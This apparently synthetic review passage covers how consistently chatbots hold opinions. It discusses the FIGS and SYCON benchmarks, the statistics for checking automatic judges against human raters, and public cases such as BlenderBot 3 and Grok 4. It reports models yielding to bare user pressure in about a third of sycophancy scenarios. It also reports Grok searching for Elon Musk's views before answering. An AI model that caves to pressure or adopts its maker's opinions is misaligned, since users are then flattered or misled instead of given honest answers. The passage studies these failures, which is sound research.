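In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues object to treating every change of position as a failure. Their benchmark has separate rules for resisting pressure and for responding to new evidence. In their example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the user only insists that the chatbot take their side, it should keep saying that nothing proves intent. If the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot should change its position.

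SYCON's measures can't distinguish these cases. To demonstrate this, Pulipaka and colleagues applied its judge prompt and counting method to 55 conversations in which the user presents valid new evidence. The chatbot, GPT-5.6-Luna, had no assigned stance, so they used its first answer as the reference. They counted a flip in 25 of the conversations. In 14 of these, their own judge found nothing wrong with the chatbot's behaviour, and in the other 11 it found only faults unrelated to the change of position.

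Counting flips also missed some failures. In nine of the 30 conversations where the chatbot never changed sides, it still accommodated the user too much, which can happen through flattery or one-sided use of the evidence.

The objection does not undermine SYCON's own debates, because the user in them never gives a reason to change. Pulipaka and colleagues accept that the measures capture how long a stance lasts. Their objection matters more when researchers apply such measures to conversations with real arguments, as Kelley and Riedl did.

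Current models still have trouble resisting pressure when they have no assigned persona. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a simulated user that adapted to their replies. On average, the models gave in to pressure that offered no new reasons in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, because the researchers designed the scenarios to keep up the pressure and favoured those that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

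Prompting the models to put accuracy first reduced the figure to 5%, but it also made many of them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate in scenarios that tested how well it acknowledged the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Designers who tell a character to stand firm therefore have reason to check whether it has also become dismissive.

*FIGS* assigns no stances, so it doesn't show how firmly the 2026 models would defend an opinion that a designer gave them. Its rules also need some adapting for a persona, because no evidence can prove that someone should like *Pulp Fiction*, and whether a reason is good depends partly on the character. A character who dislikes the film for its violence has no reason to reconsider when a user praises its structure, but a character who dislikes it because they remember a scene that is actually from another film does have a reason to reconsider.

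The designer has to decide whether the chatbot's character can be persuaded. A chatbot that must always dislike *Pulp Fiction*, perhaps because it plays a grumpy critic in a game, should keep that opinion even when the user argues well, though it can concede a point about the script. A chatbot that portrays a persuadable person, such as a voter in a simulated campaign, should be able to change its mind. Most of the prompts in these experiments gave the chatbot a view without making clear whether it could be persuaded, so a softened stance could be either a failure to keep the persona or an accurate portrayal of it.

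Turn of Flip is a suitable measure for the fixed character, whose right score is always the maximum. For the persuadable character, the labels alone aren't enough. If the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the chatbot may have been persuaded by a good argument in the user's previous message, or it may have given in to the third bare objection.

Researchers can distinguish persuasion from giving in to repeated disagreement by running the same persona through two sets of conversations of equal length. In one set, the user only repeats that they disagree, as in SYCON Bench. In the other, the user addresses the persona's stated reason for its opinion. A persuadable character should change its mind more often in the second set, and should then keep the new opinion until the user gives it another reason to change.

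## Studies comparing automatic scores with human judgement

Most of the results so far depend on a classifier or a model judge labelling replies correctly. To check this, researchers have people label a sample of the same replies and compare their labels with the automatic ones. The comparison can mislead if the statistic overstates the automatic scorer's accuracy, or if the people disagree among themselves.

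### Agreement, chance and kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If 90% of a chatbot's replies are consistent, someone who calls every reply consistent without reading it will still agree with a perfect rater 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

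Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two people rate the same 100 replies, each calls 90 consistent, and they give the same rating to 90 of them. By chance, both would say "consistent" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "inconsistent" 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They both call 85 replies consistent and 5 inconsistent, and they disagree on the other 10. Kappa is low because they agree on only 5 of the 15 replies that at least one of them calls inconsistent. If each had called half of the replies consistent, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

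Fleiss' kappa extends the comparison of observed and chance agreement to groups of more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over the items. Chance agreement depends on how often the group as a whole used each label.

Kappa becomes unreliable when nearly all the labels are the same. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), raters gave a set of written personas high marks on every criterion, yet kappa was only about 0.05. If one rater gives every item the same mark, kappa is zero, because observed and chance agreement are equal. Luo and Laban therefore reported percent agreement as well as kappa when they had people look for chatbots echoing each other, a fairly rare fault.

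Another option is a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2 × observed agreement − 1, however often the raters use each label. For the two people above, it would be 0.80 instead of 0.44. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used it to check a model judge called PACE. In the study, a language model played vulnerable users, such as people with an eating disorder, who chatted with the companion app Replika. PACE scored each simulated user's message for its fit with the persona, the scenario and the conversation so far, and triggered a new version if the score was below 0.8.

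Two researchers rated 100 of these messages and agreed on 84% of them, which gives an adjusted kappa of 0.68. This measures the researchers' agreement with each other, not with PACE, and isn't comparable with an ordinary kappa such as Cohen's. The published counts put Cohen's kappa between 0.46 and 0.48, because both researchers accepted 74 messages and so must have both rejected 10 and disagreed on 16.

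PACE's agreement with the two researchers depends on how one counts the messages the researchers disagreed about. If a message counts as acceptable only when both accepted it, PACE has an F1 score of 0.91 and, calculated the same way, a kappa of 0.61. If an average rating of 4 out of 5 is enough, seven more messages count as acceptable. PACE had accepted all seven, so its F1 score rises to 0.96 and its kappa to 0.78.

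### Correlation and ranking

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) points out that Pearson's correlation ignores differences in level and scale. An automatic judge that rated every reply two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The paper therefore adds Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower when the averages or spreads differ. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the items.

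An automatic scorer can be poor at judging single replies and still rank chatbots correctly. When Li and colleagues tested AIH, which questions chatbots about their earlier replies, its classifier's scores for single answers correlated at most 0.44 with human labels. The F1 score was 0.66, even with the cutoff that best matched those labels. Yet AIH ranked the four chatbots in the same order as each of three experts did. Errors on single answers largely cancel out over hundreds of conversations, as long as the classifier doesn't underrate one chatbot more than another.

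The match with the experts' ranking is unlikely to be luck, because four chatbots can be ranked in 24 ways. But it took more than 100 conversations per pairing to get the experts' order 95% of the time. Two of the chatbots had similar scores, and leaving one of them out halved the number of conversations needed. The experts agreed on the order but not on the scores. One gave Blender 0.55 for consistency, and another gave it 0.31.

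### The checks side by side

The table covers PACE and the main checks on measures from earlier sections (κ stands for kappa).

| Study | What people and the scorer judged | People and sample | Scorer and people | People among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (AIH) | Whether an answer contradicts an earlier reply | 3 annotators, 800 conversations | Correlation 0.44, F1 0.66 | Correlation 0.81 with the group's decision |
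| Li and colleagues (AIH) | Which chatbots are more consistent | 3 experts, 4 chatbots | Same order | Same order |
| Lotfi and colleagues (ConsisTest) | Whether an answer matches a stated fact | 1,000 answers scored by hand | Squared error 0.047 (hybrid), 0.220 (NLI alone) | – |
| Liu and colleagues (steerability) | Which of two opposed stances a statement supports | Online workers, 1,200 statements | F1 96.3%, κ 0.81 | – |
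| Hong and colleagues (SYCON Bench) | Whether a reply expresses the assigned stance | 100 debates | 98.4%, κ 0.92 | – |
| Hong and colleagues (SYCON Bench) | Whether a reply challenges an implied stereotype | 100 conversations | 86.4%, κ 0.69 | – |
| Hong and colleagues (SYCON Bench) | Whether a reply corrects an implied falsehood | 100 conversations | 81.0%, κ 0.63 | – |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Whether a reply is consistent | 30 online workers, 75 questions | 80%, κ 0.55 | 73%, κ 0.30 |
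| Juneja and Lomidze (PACE) | Whether a message fits the persona and scenario | 2 researchers, 100 messages | F1 0.91 or 0.96 | 84%, adjusted κ 0.68 |
| Song and colleagues | Whether a reply entails or contradicts a persona sentence | 5 people, 450 pairs | Chart only | – |

Each of Li's annotators gave labels that had a correlation of 0.81 with the group's decision, but this overstates their agreement because the decision included the annotator's own vote. If three annotators chose their labels by tossing coins, each would still have a correlation of about 0.5 with the group's decision.

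The ConsisTest figures are average squared differences between an automatic score and a human one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. The human scores averaged 0.645. Giving every answer that score would produce an error of at most 0.645 × 0.355, or 0.229. The NLI classifier trained on Dialogue NLI was hardly better than this (0.220), and a general NLI classifier was worse (0.256). Counting expected keywords gave 0.131. Lotfi and colleagues designed the hybrid for these questions and don't present it as a measure for general use.

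In the check by Liu and colleagues, the kappa is more informative than the F1 score. If 85% of the statements supported the assigned stance, roughly the average in their experiment, a judge that always chose that stance would have an F1 score of about 92%. GPT-4 and the workers differed mostly over statements that had little to do with the stance or mentioned both sides. The workers had to explain any label that differed from GPT-4's, which may have discouraged disagreement if they wrote the explanations while labelling.

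SYCON Bench had the best result, a kappa of 0.92 in debates. Its figures imply that about 81% agreement would be expected by chance, almost the same as in the worked example, so kappa can be high even when most labels are the same. Hong and colleagues attribute the result to the explicit stances and polarised replies in the debates. Agreement was lower in the benchmark's two other scenarios, where users only implied a stereotype or a false belief and the chatbot often responded indirectly. All the replies in this check came from one model, DeepSeek-V3.

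### Conflicting figures for persona consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues used scores from a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, both to train their chatbots and to test them, so their validation of the judge matters more than most. Thirty online workers rated lines of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). The researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent and compared the results with the judge's verdicts.

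The paper gives two sets of averages.

| | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people | 80.03%, κ 0.552 | 76.73%, κ 0.400 |
| People among themselves | 72.91%, κ 0.303 | 69.16%, κ 0.063 |

The nine rows behind the first average come to 80.7% and 0.546, which differ only slightly from the stated figures. The gap between 0.303 and 0.063 matters more, because 0.063 would mean that people agreed barely more often than chance. The text's kappas for the student and patient roles do match the tables, so its overall averages may come from an earlier analysis.

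One row, for answers to questions about the persona in open conversation, reports 49.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.504. These can't come from the same labels. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The right-hand side is never negative, so kappa is never higher than agreement. With two labels, Fleiss' chance agreement is at least 50%, so 49.6% agreement would make kappa slightly negative. The two printed figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests a mistake in preparing the table. Without this row, the judge's average agreement would be 85%, and its average kappa would still be 0.55.

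The result for whether replies in open conversation fit earlier ones resembles the worked example. The automatic judge and the human raters agreed 94.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.47. Nearly all the replies were consistent, so the high percentage is weak evidence that the judge can find the few that weren't.

Agreement among people also differed between tasks. Their kappa averaged 0.303, but it was 0.50 for questions about the persona and only 0.21 to 0.26 for ratings of the conversations themselves.

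### When people disagree with each other

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that their automatic judge is more reliable than human raters, because its ratings agreed with people's ratings more than those agreed with one another. But the two levels of agreement may not be comparable. The paper describes comparing the judge with the consensus of many raters, which contains less random error than one rater's answers.

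A model judge can also agree with individual people more often than those people agree with each other. Suppose each reply has a correct label, people find it 75% of the time, a judge finds it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are all independent. Two people will then agree on 62.5% of replies, and a person and the judge on 70%. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports this pattern when people and models compared how satisfied the user was in two dialogues. People agreed with each other 47% of the time (κ 0.19) and with two model judges 59% of the time on average (κ 0.34).

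In this example the judge really is better than the people. But the same pattern could appear if the judge and most people relied on the same superficial cue, such as a tone that suits the character, and missed factual contradictions.

Low agreement among human raters also limits how closely any automatic score can match their ratings. If raters make independent errors, no score can have a higher correlation with a single rater than the square root of the correlation between two raters. For two labels, Fleiss' kappa is close to the correlation between two raters, so a kappa of 0.24 implies a maximum of about 0.49. A correlation below this maximum may be due to errors in the score, the ratings or both.

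More raters per item help. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over n raters is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If individual raters' scores correlate at 0.24, the reliability of their average is 0.61 with five raters and 0.90 with thirty. With enough raters, the average is a stable estimate of what a typical rater thinks. But a chatbot trained to satisfy that typical rater can still seem inconsistent to many of its users, because they disagree about what consistency is.

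Raters can also agree but provide little evidence about consistency if they label most replies neutral, as the five raters did for Song and colleagues. Those labels were reasonable, since a classifier labelled about half of even the human replies in PersonaChat as neither supporting nor contradicting the persona.

The researchers then drew 150 pairs of replies and persona sentences from each of the classifier's three categories, and had the same people rate them from 0 (definite contradiction) to 4 (definite entailment). More than half of the pairs that the classifier had labelled as entailment averaged at least 2.5, so a sizeable minority may have scored lower. Song and colleagues describe the agreement as relatively good but give no coefficient. Drawing equal numbers from each category makes sense for testing rare labels, but the result doesn't show the classifier's accuracy on ordinary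 conversation, where most replies are neutral.

Agreement was even lower in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026), where online workers judged whether replies used the persona appropriately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic related to kappa that also works for scales, was 0.155. The C score, which adds up a reply's entailments and contradictions of the persona, had no discernible relationship with their ratings. Even a good measure would have a low correlation when raters disagree this much, but the result is also consistent with the C score's tendency to be higher for replies that recite the persona, which is seldom appropriate.

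### Judges of character in newer studies

*PersonaEval* (2025) noted a lack of systematic tests of model judges for role-play. Several later papers compared their own model judges with human judgement, and agreement was usually higher on narrow questions than on broad ones.

*DREAM* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of five fans of the books concerned, who judged pairs of outputs from chatbots playing literary characters. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 and was highest for contradictions in time, such as a character mentioning events that haven't happened yet. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which used a detailed checklist, three people's kappas with the automatic judge were between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 among themselves. But on whether the style stayed consistent across turns, one person's kappa with the judge was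 only 0.06, and people also agreed poorly with one another.

Broader judgements gave mixed results. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between a model judge and people for imitations of real social media influencers. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) found higher correlations, 0.82 and 0.84, between GPT-5.1 and two people who scored role-play answers to 200 queries. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with each other.

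In *CPO* (2025), five people and three model judges compared pairs of role-play dialogues. The judges became less accurate as the people agreed less. Even when all five people agreed, DeepSeek-R1, the judge the researchers selected, chose the same answer only 73.9% of the time.

### Judges of stance, and the gap for named entities

Automatic scores agree most with human judgement when the task is to decide which of two opposed stances a text supports. Newer automatic judges also do fairly well at rating replies in debates. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a Gemini model rated how far each reply agreed with another participant. One of the researchers confirmed 43 of 50 labels (κ 0.80). Claude Opus 5.5, which did not see Gemini's labels, matched 44 of the 50 (κ 0.83).

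Raters agree less when the categories are finer. For *Argument Collapse* (2026), a researcher and a Gemini model each sorted 20 essays into five levels, from strong opposition to strong support, and agreed on 70% (κ 0.63). Short texts can be hard to label even with three options. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposed, neutral or supportive, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. When a model and one student were each compared with the consensus of the other three students, the model came at least as close as the student in 94% of comparisons.

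Some studies measure agreement among model judges. Three current models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached an alpha of 0.91 on political stance in one of the two tests in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), but only 0.60 on the war between Russia and Ukraine. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.79 on 200 open-ended answers, about the same as the 0.77 between people. However, judges can agree and still be wrong. Leins and colleagues warn that the high agreement among their own four judges doesn't show that people would agree with them.

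None of these checks isolates opinions about named entities. The closest recent one, *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), compares how two people and Microsoft's phi-4 judged whether each of 150 sentences from news reports was for or against any entity, or took no stance. The people agreed with each other on 86% of the sentences (κ 0.77) and with phi-4 on 73% and 70% (κ 0.62 and 0.58). Because agreement with phi-4 was lower, many of its disagreements with them were probably its mistakes. Phi-4 is a small model, and a leading one might do better.

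A text can also praise one entity and criticise another, as in the KOMODIS example about Pulp Fiction and Bruce Willis. *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires* (2026) therefore used gpt-5-mini to list the organisations in each social media post and label the stance towards each one separately. The researchers chose that model for its performance on 200 human-labelled posts.

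Galetzka's 2022 test may still be the most direct one for chatbot replies about films and actors, and its classifier wasn't accurate enough to replace human readers. A current model judge would probably do much better if it only had to decide whether a reply is favourable to Pulp Fiction, unfavourable or neither. But the high kappas for opposed stances come mostly from policy questions and polarised replies, so they don't show how well a judge would handle a remark like "suitable for background noise".

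## Observations of chatbots in public use

Users and journalists have found public chatbots contradicting themselves or repeating other people's opinions about well-known people. These cases prove that chatbots can do this but not how often they do, because people share the answers that surprise them and nobody counts the ordinary conversations. Outsiders also often can't read a chatbot's instructions, so they can't tell whether it departed from an assigned opinion or was never assigned one.

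Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford University chatbot, is better documented than most because its developers published its rules and compared three versions of them with real users.

### A chatbot that fitted its opinions to the user

Stanford entered Chirpy Cardinal in the 2019 Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon connected American users of its voice assistant to a randomly chosen chatbot. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes the chatbot's module for exchanging opinions, which was meant to give it a convincing personality. The team collected 900,000 tweets in which people said they liked or disliked something and gave a reason using the word "because". From these they approved 1,012 reasons by hand, covering 109 popular topics such as animals, foods, films and days of the week, and left out anything controversial.

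When a user mentioned an approved topic, the chatbot asked whether they liked it, and a sentiment classifier labelled the answer. The chatbot then agreed or disagreed. Either way, it then asked about a related topic, and on that topic it always agreed with the user.

Chirpy Cardinal had no assigned opinion of cats. In the researchers' demonstrations, it told one cat lover that it liked cats too because they are fluffy, and told another that it wasn't a fan because cats don't respect its personal space. Its opinion depended on the user's answer and on which of three policies it was following. To compare the policies, the researchers had the chatbot ask users whether they wanted to keep sharing opinions.

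| Policy on the first topic | Share of traffic | Users who wanted to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 50% | 58.7% (± 0.9) |
| Ask for the user's reason, then disagree | 30% | 58.7% (± 1.3) |
| Disagree at once, then come round to the user's view | 20% | 52.7% (± 3.5) |

These figures suggest that a chatbot can keep a steady opinion without making the conversation much less pleasant, since users were as willing to continue with a chatbot that politely disagreed as with one that always agreed. The least popular chatbot was the one that abandoned its opinion. But it also objected before hearing the user's reason, so its bluntness may have put people off more than its change of mind did.

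The margins of error are a reason for caution. Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) repeat the figures in a second paper called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, about a later version of the chatbot, and state that the margins are 95% confidence intervals. Margins of that size imply about 12,600, 5,700 and 800 answers, so both policies that involved disagreement produced fewer answers than expected from their share of traffic.

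The policies may have run for different lengths of time. But the module also dropped the subject whenever a user replied in fewer than four words, unless the reply contained a phrase like "me too". Users who disagreed with the chatbot would have said "me too" less often, so more of them may have left before the question came up. The percentages would then understate the negative effect of disagreeing.

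Agreeing with the user about the next topic works only for a chatbot without fixed opinions. A persona that dislikes Pulp Fiction may also have an assigned opinion of the next film, and the user may not share it. The designer could get a similar effect by having the chatbot move on to a popular film that the persona is supposed to like.

### BlenderBot 3 on Mark Zuckerberg

Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, and people soon asked what it thought of the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *'He's too creepy'* (Chang, 2022) reports that Sarah Jackson, a journalist at Business Insider, got opposite answers to nearly the same question. The chatbot called Zuckerberg a great guy and praised his philanthropy when she asked "What are your thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?", but called him "too creepy and manipulative" when she asked "Do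 you have any thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?" It told Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, that it had no strong feelings about Zuckerberg.

The change of wording may not have caused the reversal. Jackson asked each version only once, and the chatbot might have answered the same question differently a second time by chance.

Adi Robertson, a journalist at The Verge, found similar contradictions by talking to the chatbot in separate browser sessions, which cleared its memory. Robertson's article, *You can turn Meta's chatbot against Mark Zuckerberg*, reports that the chatbot said in one session that Zuckerberg was unethical because of Facebook's record on privacy, and in another that it respected him as an entrepreneur and philanthropist. It also said in one session that it loved Johnny Depp as an actor, and in another that his characters were weird and creepy.

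The chatbot's design helps to explain this. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that first determines whether to search the internet and whether to consult its long-term memory. The model adds any useful results to the conversation and then writes its reply. It also stores summaries of what each speaker says, so a remark about a black cat might become "I have a black cat". A stored opinion could help the chatbot stay consistent later in the same session, but a new session would start without it.

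The chatbot's memory could also change its opinions. After discussing other subjects in the session where it had said it respected Zuckerberg, the chatbot told Robertson that it wouldn't trust Zuckerberg with the power of a president because he didn't seem to care about people's privacy. Users could click on a message to see what had gone into it, and here the chatbot had stored a note that the user was interested in Zuckerberg's ethics. Robertson concluded that this note had shaped the later replies. The change is less stark than the contradictions between sessions, because someone can respect a businessman without wanting him as president.

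Robertson attributes the chatbot's statements to what other people have written about Zuckerberg, rather than to any coherent opinion of its own. If Meta assigned it no view of him, these answers were not failures of adherence. They show how a chatbot may talk about a famous person when its designer hasn't assigned it an opinion. The same was true of basic facts about itself. Meyer (2022) notes in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* that it claimed in various conversations to be a Christian and a plumber.

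From the start, Meta AI (2022) had described the chatbot as occasionally inconsistent. Within days it had collected 70,000 conversations. It reported that the quarter of participants who gave feedback flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic.

These figures don't show how often the chatbot contradicted itself. The feedback form had no option for contradictions, so a user who noticed one had to choose "nonsensical / incorrect" or "other". Most users also couldn't tell that its opinion varied between sessions, because they would have heard only one version, such as that Zuckerberg was a great guy.

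### Grok and the opinions of Elon Musk

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025, it expressed an assigned view and an inferred one within days of each other.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had changed the system prompt to make Grok assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Since the instruction is known, researchers could test whether Grok follows it by asking about news coverage and comparing the answers with the prompt.

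Grok 4, which xAI introduced on 9 July, appeared to infer its views from Musk's. The model displays its reasoning, and users saw it looking up his opinions before it answered. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* describes a test by the programmer Simon Willison, in which Grok searched the social network X for anything Musk had said about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok's explanation was that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

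Others also found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's views on sensitive topics. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. In his test, 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch then reproduced the behaviour on several other controversial topics. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed it with a question about whether to colonise Mars.

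So many independent observers saw Grok search for Musk's statements that there is little doubt it did so. Their tests don't establish how often this happened in ordinary use, because the testers chose subjects on which Musk was likely to have spoken. The citations also show only where the model looked, not which side it took. To find out whether Grok adopted Musk's opinions, someone would have to compare its final answers with his statements, and preferably with the answers it gave when it couldn't search for them.

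The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) distinguished in its title between the model's behavior and its official instructions. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), when Grok 4 was asked a question like "What do you think?", it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Its reasoning also identified xAI as its maker, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them.

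xAI's account fits the reasoning that users saw, though xAI also has the most interest in denying that it assigned the opinions. Readers can check a published prompt for such an instruction, but they can't tell from it what the model learned in training. When the first reports appeared, xAI had not published a system card, where AI companies usually describe a new model and how they tested it.

xAI changed the instructions at least twice. By 13 July, as The Decoder reported, the prompt told Grok not to form preferences on subjective questions automatically from its developers' public statements, Musk's in particular. It called that behaviour wrong for a "truth-seeking AI" and added that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. Two days later xAI announced a further change, and Willison picked out a new line requiring Grok's responses to come from its "independent analysis". The Decoder's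 *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) attributes the claim of success to the company.

The two changes told Grok where not to get its opinions, but not what to think about Israel or immigration, so an answer that critics disliked would not be a failure to adhere to an assigned opinion. The case suggests that a persona with no assigned opinion on a subject won't necessarily be neutral about it. The model may instead draw on what it knows about its maker, much as the personas in the Spanish experiment acquired views of politicians that nobody had given them. A designer who wants a character to have no opinion of a public figure should probably say so in the prompt.

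### How people respond to a chatbot that takes sides

News reports about BlenderBot and Grok seldom show how ordinary users react to a chatbot with opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this question with 83 students recruited from specific institutions.

Each participant talked with one of three chatbots about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. All three were based on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The balanced chatbot gave one argument for the participant's view and one against it. The reinforcing chatbot always agreed and added a supporting argument, and the opposing chatbot always disagreed and argued back. The conversations lasted five to ten rounds.

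Participants then discussed the same question in a text chat with a research assistant, whom they took for another participant. The research assistant disagreed with them from a script and gradually moved towards a consensus. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot | Participants | Average trust | Changed their opinion after the chatbot | Rounds in which they agreed with the person |
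|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 | 31% | 39% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 5.17 | 33% | 49% |
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 | 59% | 31% |

Participants trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than the other two, although its average rating was above the middle of the scale. The questions favoured the balanced chatbot because they asked whether the advice seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda. A character with a firm opinion isn't supposed to seem objective, so a low score on these questions doesn't necessarily mean people would dislike talking to it.

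The opposing chatbot also seems to have changed more minds. Its lead over the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. The paper's summary table lists its lead over the reinforcing chatbot as significant too, but in the test reported in the text, that difference was not significant.

The participants' written comments are more directly relevant to consistency. Of the 27 people who talked to the opposing chatbot, two said that it changed its opinion, and one of them found it unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Three called it pushy or rigid.

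Song and colleagues explain the changes as a by-product of the chatbot's instructions, which required it to oppose whatever the participant said but gave it no opinion of its own about economic growth. If a participant switched sides, the chatbot had to switch too, so it could contradict itself while following its instructions perfectly.

That explanation doesn't fit the quoted comment very well, because a chatbot that always opposes the user should move away from the user's opinion, not towards it. The participant may have meant an opinion they no longer held, but the chatbot may also have changed its position when questioned, as some models did in the debate experiments.

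Two and three people are too few to estimate how many users would mind either fault. Participants made these comments in answer to open questions about their impressions, so others may have noticed a change of opinion without mentioning it. Sixteen of the 27 participants changed their own stated opinion by the end of the chat, but some may have done so too late for the chatbot to respond.

Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots, each with its own viewpoint, so that none has to change sides to keep the discussion going. Each would then have a fixed opinion that researchers could check, and would sometimes agree with the user, which the opposing chatbot was never allowed to do.
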